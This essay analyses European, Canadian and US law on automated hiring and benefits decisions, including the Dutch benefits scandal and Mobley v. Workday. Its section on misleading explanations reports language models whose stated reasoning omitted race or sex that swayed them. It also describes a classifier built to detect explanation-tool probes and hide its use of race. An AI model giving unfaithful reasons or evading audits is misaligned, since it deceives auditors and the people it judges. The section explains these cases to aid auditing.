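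No parent could have discovered the role of nationality from her own letter. It took lawyers with many similar clients, journalists, and an investigation by the Dutch data protection regulator to uncover it. In 2021 the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully handling nationality data. The government had resigned over the scandal that January and had promised each victim at least €30,000.

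The biased algorithm was only partly to blame. The repayment rule would have ruined families even if officials had picked them at random. Bias affected which families faced the rule, and secrecy kept them from finding that out.

### The law in Europe, Canada and California

The main European protection is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention, explain their side and contest the decision.

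The word "solely" could have let an employer escape Article 22 by having a person click "reject". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, Article 22 would probably cover a hospital that never reads applications scored below 4.

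The court strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025, in a case where an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of a credit check. It held that she was entitled to an understandable account of how the credit agency had used her data. Giving her a complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the agency claimed a trade secret, a court or regulator would have to see the secret and weigh the agency's interest in keeping it against her rights.

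The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination and to address them. Article 14 requires them to design systems so that a person can understand, disregard or override the output. Article 86 entitles people to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them.

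The Act, as passed in 2024, applied all three articles to hiring systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone Articles 10 and 14 for these systems, until 2 December 2027 at the latest. On that timetable, Rosa couldn't yet rely on either. The proposal didn't name Article 86, but that article covers only high-risk systems, and the Commission also proposed to delay the rules for classifying them.

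Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closest to covering every step of Rosa's challenge. Departments must give notice before a decision and a meaningful explanation afterwards, tell people how to challenge the result, test the system for unintended bias before launch, and publish an assessment of its impact. A person must make the final decision in cases with the greatest impact. But the directive binds only federal institutions, so it wouldn't help someone rejected by a private hospital.

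Rules from California's privacy regulator apply from 1 January 2027 to businesses already using automated systems for important decisions. A business must give notice before using such a system, explain the logic and result on request, and in many cases let people opt out. It can refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a qualified person with power to overturn the decision. An employer can also refuse if it uses the system only to assess how well applicants would do the job, provided the system works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

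These rules apply only when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer avoids them if a person who understands the score considers it alongside other information and has authority to change the result. That gives employers a good incentive to use such reviewers, but an applicant can't easily check whether they do. Applicants also can't sue under these rules, because only the regulator and the state's attorney general can enforce them. California's civil-rights rules are more useful for proving bias because, since October 2025, they have required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years.

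### Disparate impact in the United States

US law has long allowed people to challenge a hiring practice for its disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. This suits cases of inherited bias because an applicant doesn't have to prove that an engineer or a manager was prejudiced. Under the test Congress wrote into Title VII, the main job-discrimination law, in 1991, the applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if it does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective, less harmful alternative.

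The federal government now reads this test very narrowly. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion issued to the EEOC on 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concludes that the commission's interpretation is unconstitutional. It argues that nearly every hiring practice disadvantages some group, so employers who fear liability for unequal results will start making decisions based on race. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better.

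The opinion would therefore limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. An employer would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise. The applicant would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an alternative would work just as well without costing more.

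On this reading, Rosa would almost certainly lose a claim based on national origin. Scoring nurses' qualifications plainly serves a valid purpose, and she can't name a better model without access to the hospital's data. The health-cost program that underestimated Black patients' needs did serious harm, apparently through an honest mistake, which shows why looking for signs of intent is a poor way to find inherited bias.

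The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind courts. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion doesn't amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the opinion misdescribes how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute's text and purpose, according to a summary of their essay in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). The opinion doesn't address age discrimination, and it accepts that statistics can be evidence of intentional discrimination.

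In practice, applicants have lost much of the government's help. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* presents the opinion as part of carrying out Executive Order 14281, which rejected much of disparate-impact liability. According to Paretti's *EEOC to Close Investigations of Disparate Impact Discrimination*, the EEOC had already planned to close almost all charges based only on disparate impact by 30 September 2025. People whose charges it closed were expected to get letters allowing them to sue, but they would have to find their own lawyers and statisticians.

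### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023. He alleges that companies using Workday's platform rejected him for more than 100 positions, often within minutes (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). He and the applicants who joined him bring discrimination claims based on race, sex, age and disability under federal and California law.

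Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, so the first major dispute was whether rejected applicants could sue it. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the case could go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Employers had allegedly given its software the traditional hiring task of rejecting some applicants and recommending others. If a company could avoid the law by giving that task to a vendor, applicants would lose their protection. Lin rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination.

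On 22 June 2026 Lin went further under California law. She rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on its customers' liability, and held that it can be directly liable for its own part in screening applicants (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). She also held that the law can cover applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. If other courts agree, vendors and employers won't be able to escape responsibility simply by blaming each other.

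In the same order, Lin allowed a disability claim from an applicant who has asthma and has survived cancer. Lin dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the applicant hadn't asked permission to add it, and struck out the theory that Workday was liable as an employer using its own tools for a similar reason.

The age claim has become the largest part of the case, and the Justice Department's opinion doesn't address it. But federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that job applicants, unlike employees, can't bring disparate-impact claims under the age-discrimination law. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that Lin allowed the claim and, in July 2026, refused to let Workday appeal immediately.

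The applicants have had trouble getting the evidence an audit would need. Workday tests its tools for bias, but on 29 May a magistrate judge refused to make it hand over the test data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that the data was privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected it to give legal advice. Workday did not lose that privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public fact sheet. The magistrate also found that Workday doesn't control its customers' records of applicants, although some customers had told the applicants to get those records from Workday. She did order Workday to produce its own workforce reports, because it uses the same tools to hire its staff.

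These rulings decide who may sue and what they may see. The June decision wasn't a final ruling on the merits, and no court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. According to Sellers, court filings indicate that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through the software in the period at issue, but we can't tell from that figure how many rejections involved AI, let alone bias.

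### Explanations that mislead

A right to reasons is of little use if the reasons are false. In the résumé audits, language models sometimes changed a decision when only a candidate's apparent race or sex changed, but race and sex never appeared in their reasoning.

Software built to explain other software can also be made to give false explanations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built a program that classified defendants by race but hid this from two popular explanation tools. These tools make many altered copies of a person's record and measure how the output changes. Many of the copies look unlike any real person, so the program could detect them and switch from race to a harmless factor. The tools often listed that factor as the main reason for the program's decisions.

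An auditor can make this trick harder by testing the system with realistic records. Stated reasons can be useful even when they are incomplete, because people can hold the institution to them. If the hospital tells Rosa that it rejected her only because of the gap in her work history, then correcting the gap should get her an interview. If it doesn't, she has evidence that the hospital left something out.

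### Who appeals

Appeals also favour people with time, money and confidence. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 100 qualified nurses who trained at home and 200 who trained abroad. Half of the first group appeal, but only a tenth of the second do, perhaps because nurses trained abroad don't know the rules or fear being seen as troublemakers. If 80% of appeals succeed, 60 nurses from the first group and 184 from the second remain wrongly rejected. Both groups are better off, but the second now has about three times as many wrongful rejections as the first, up from twice as many.

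This is a serious objection to relying on appeals alone. The best reply is to make one person's successful appeal count for others. If Rosa's case shows that the model undervalues Philippine certificates, the hospital can rescore everyone who has one, including nurses who never appealed. A group lawsuit like Mobley's does something similar by spreading the cost among thousands of people, though Mobley's has already taken more than three years. Rescoring old applications can't free up jobs that other people now hold, so it works best when the hospital finds the problem early.

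### Compliance without justification

An organisation can follow every rule about notices and audits without showing that its decisions are justified. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers to publish a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024), they found audits from only 18. The others didn't necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. The law also sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish a selection-rate ratio of 0.5 and still meet its duty to audit. It doesn't require an audit to examine age or disability, both at issue in *Mobley*.

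*When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues more broadly that firms find it relatively easy to equalise results between groups, and can do so to avoid asking whether they should use a system at all. A defender of regulation can answer that these problems come from weak rules. A stronger law could require an independent auditor, cover every group with a plausible complaint, and make the employer show that its score predicts good work.

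That answer is convincing for hiring, where employers already have a general right to choose their staff, but less so for the city's benefits program. If the vendor chose the cut-off of 70, a claimant with excellent rights of appeal can get her own payment restored but has no say in how many innocent households the program flags next month.
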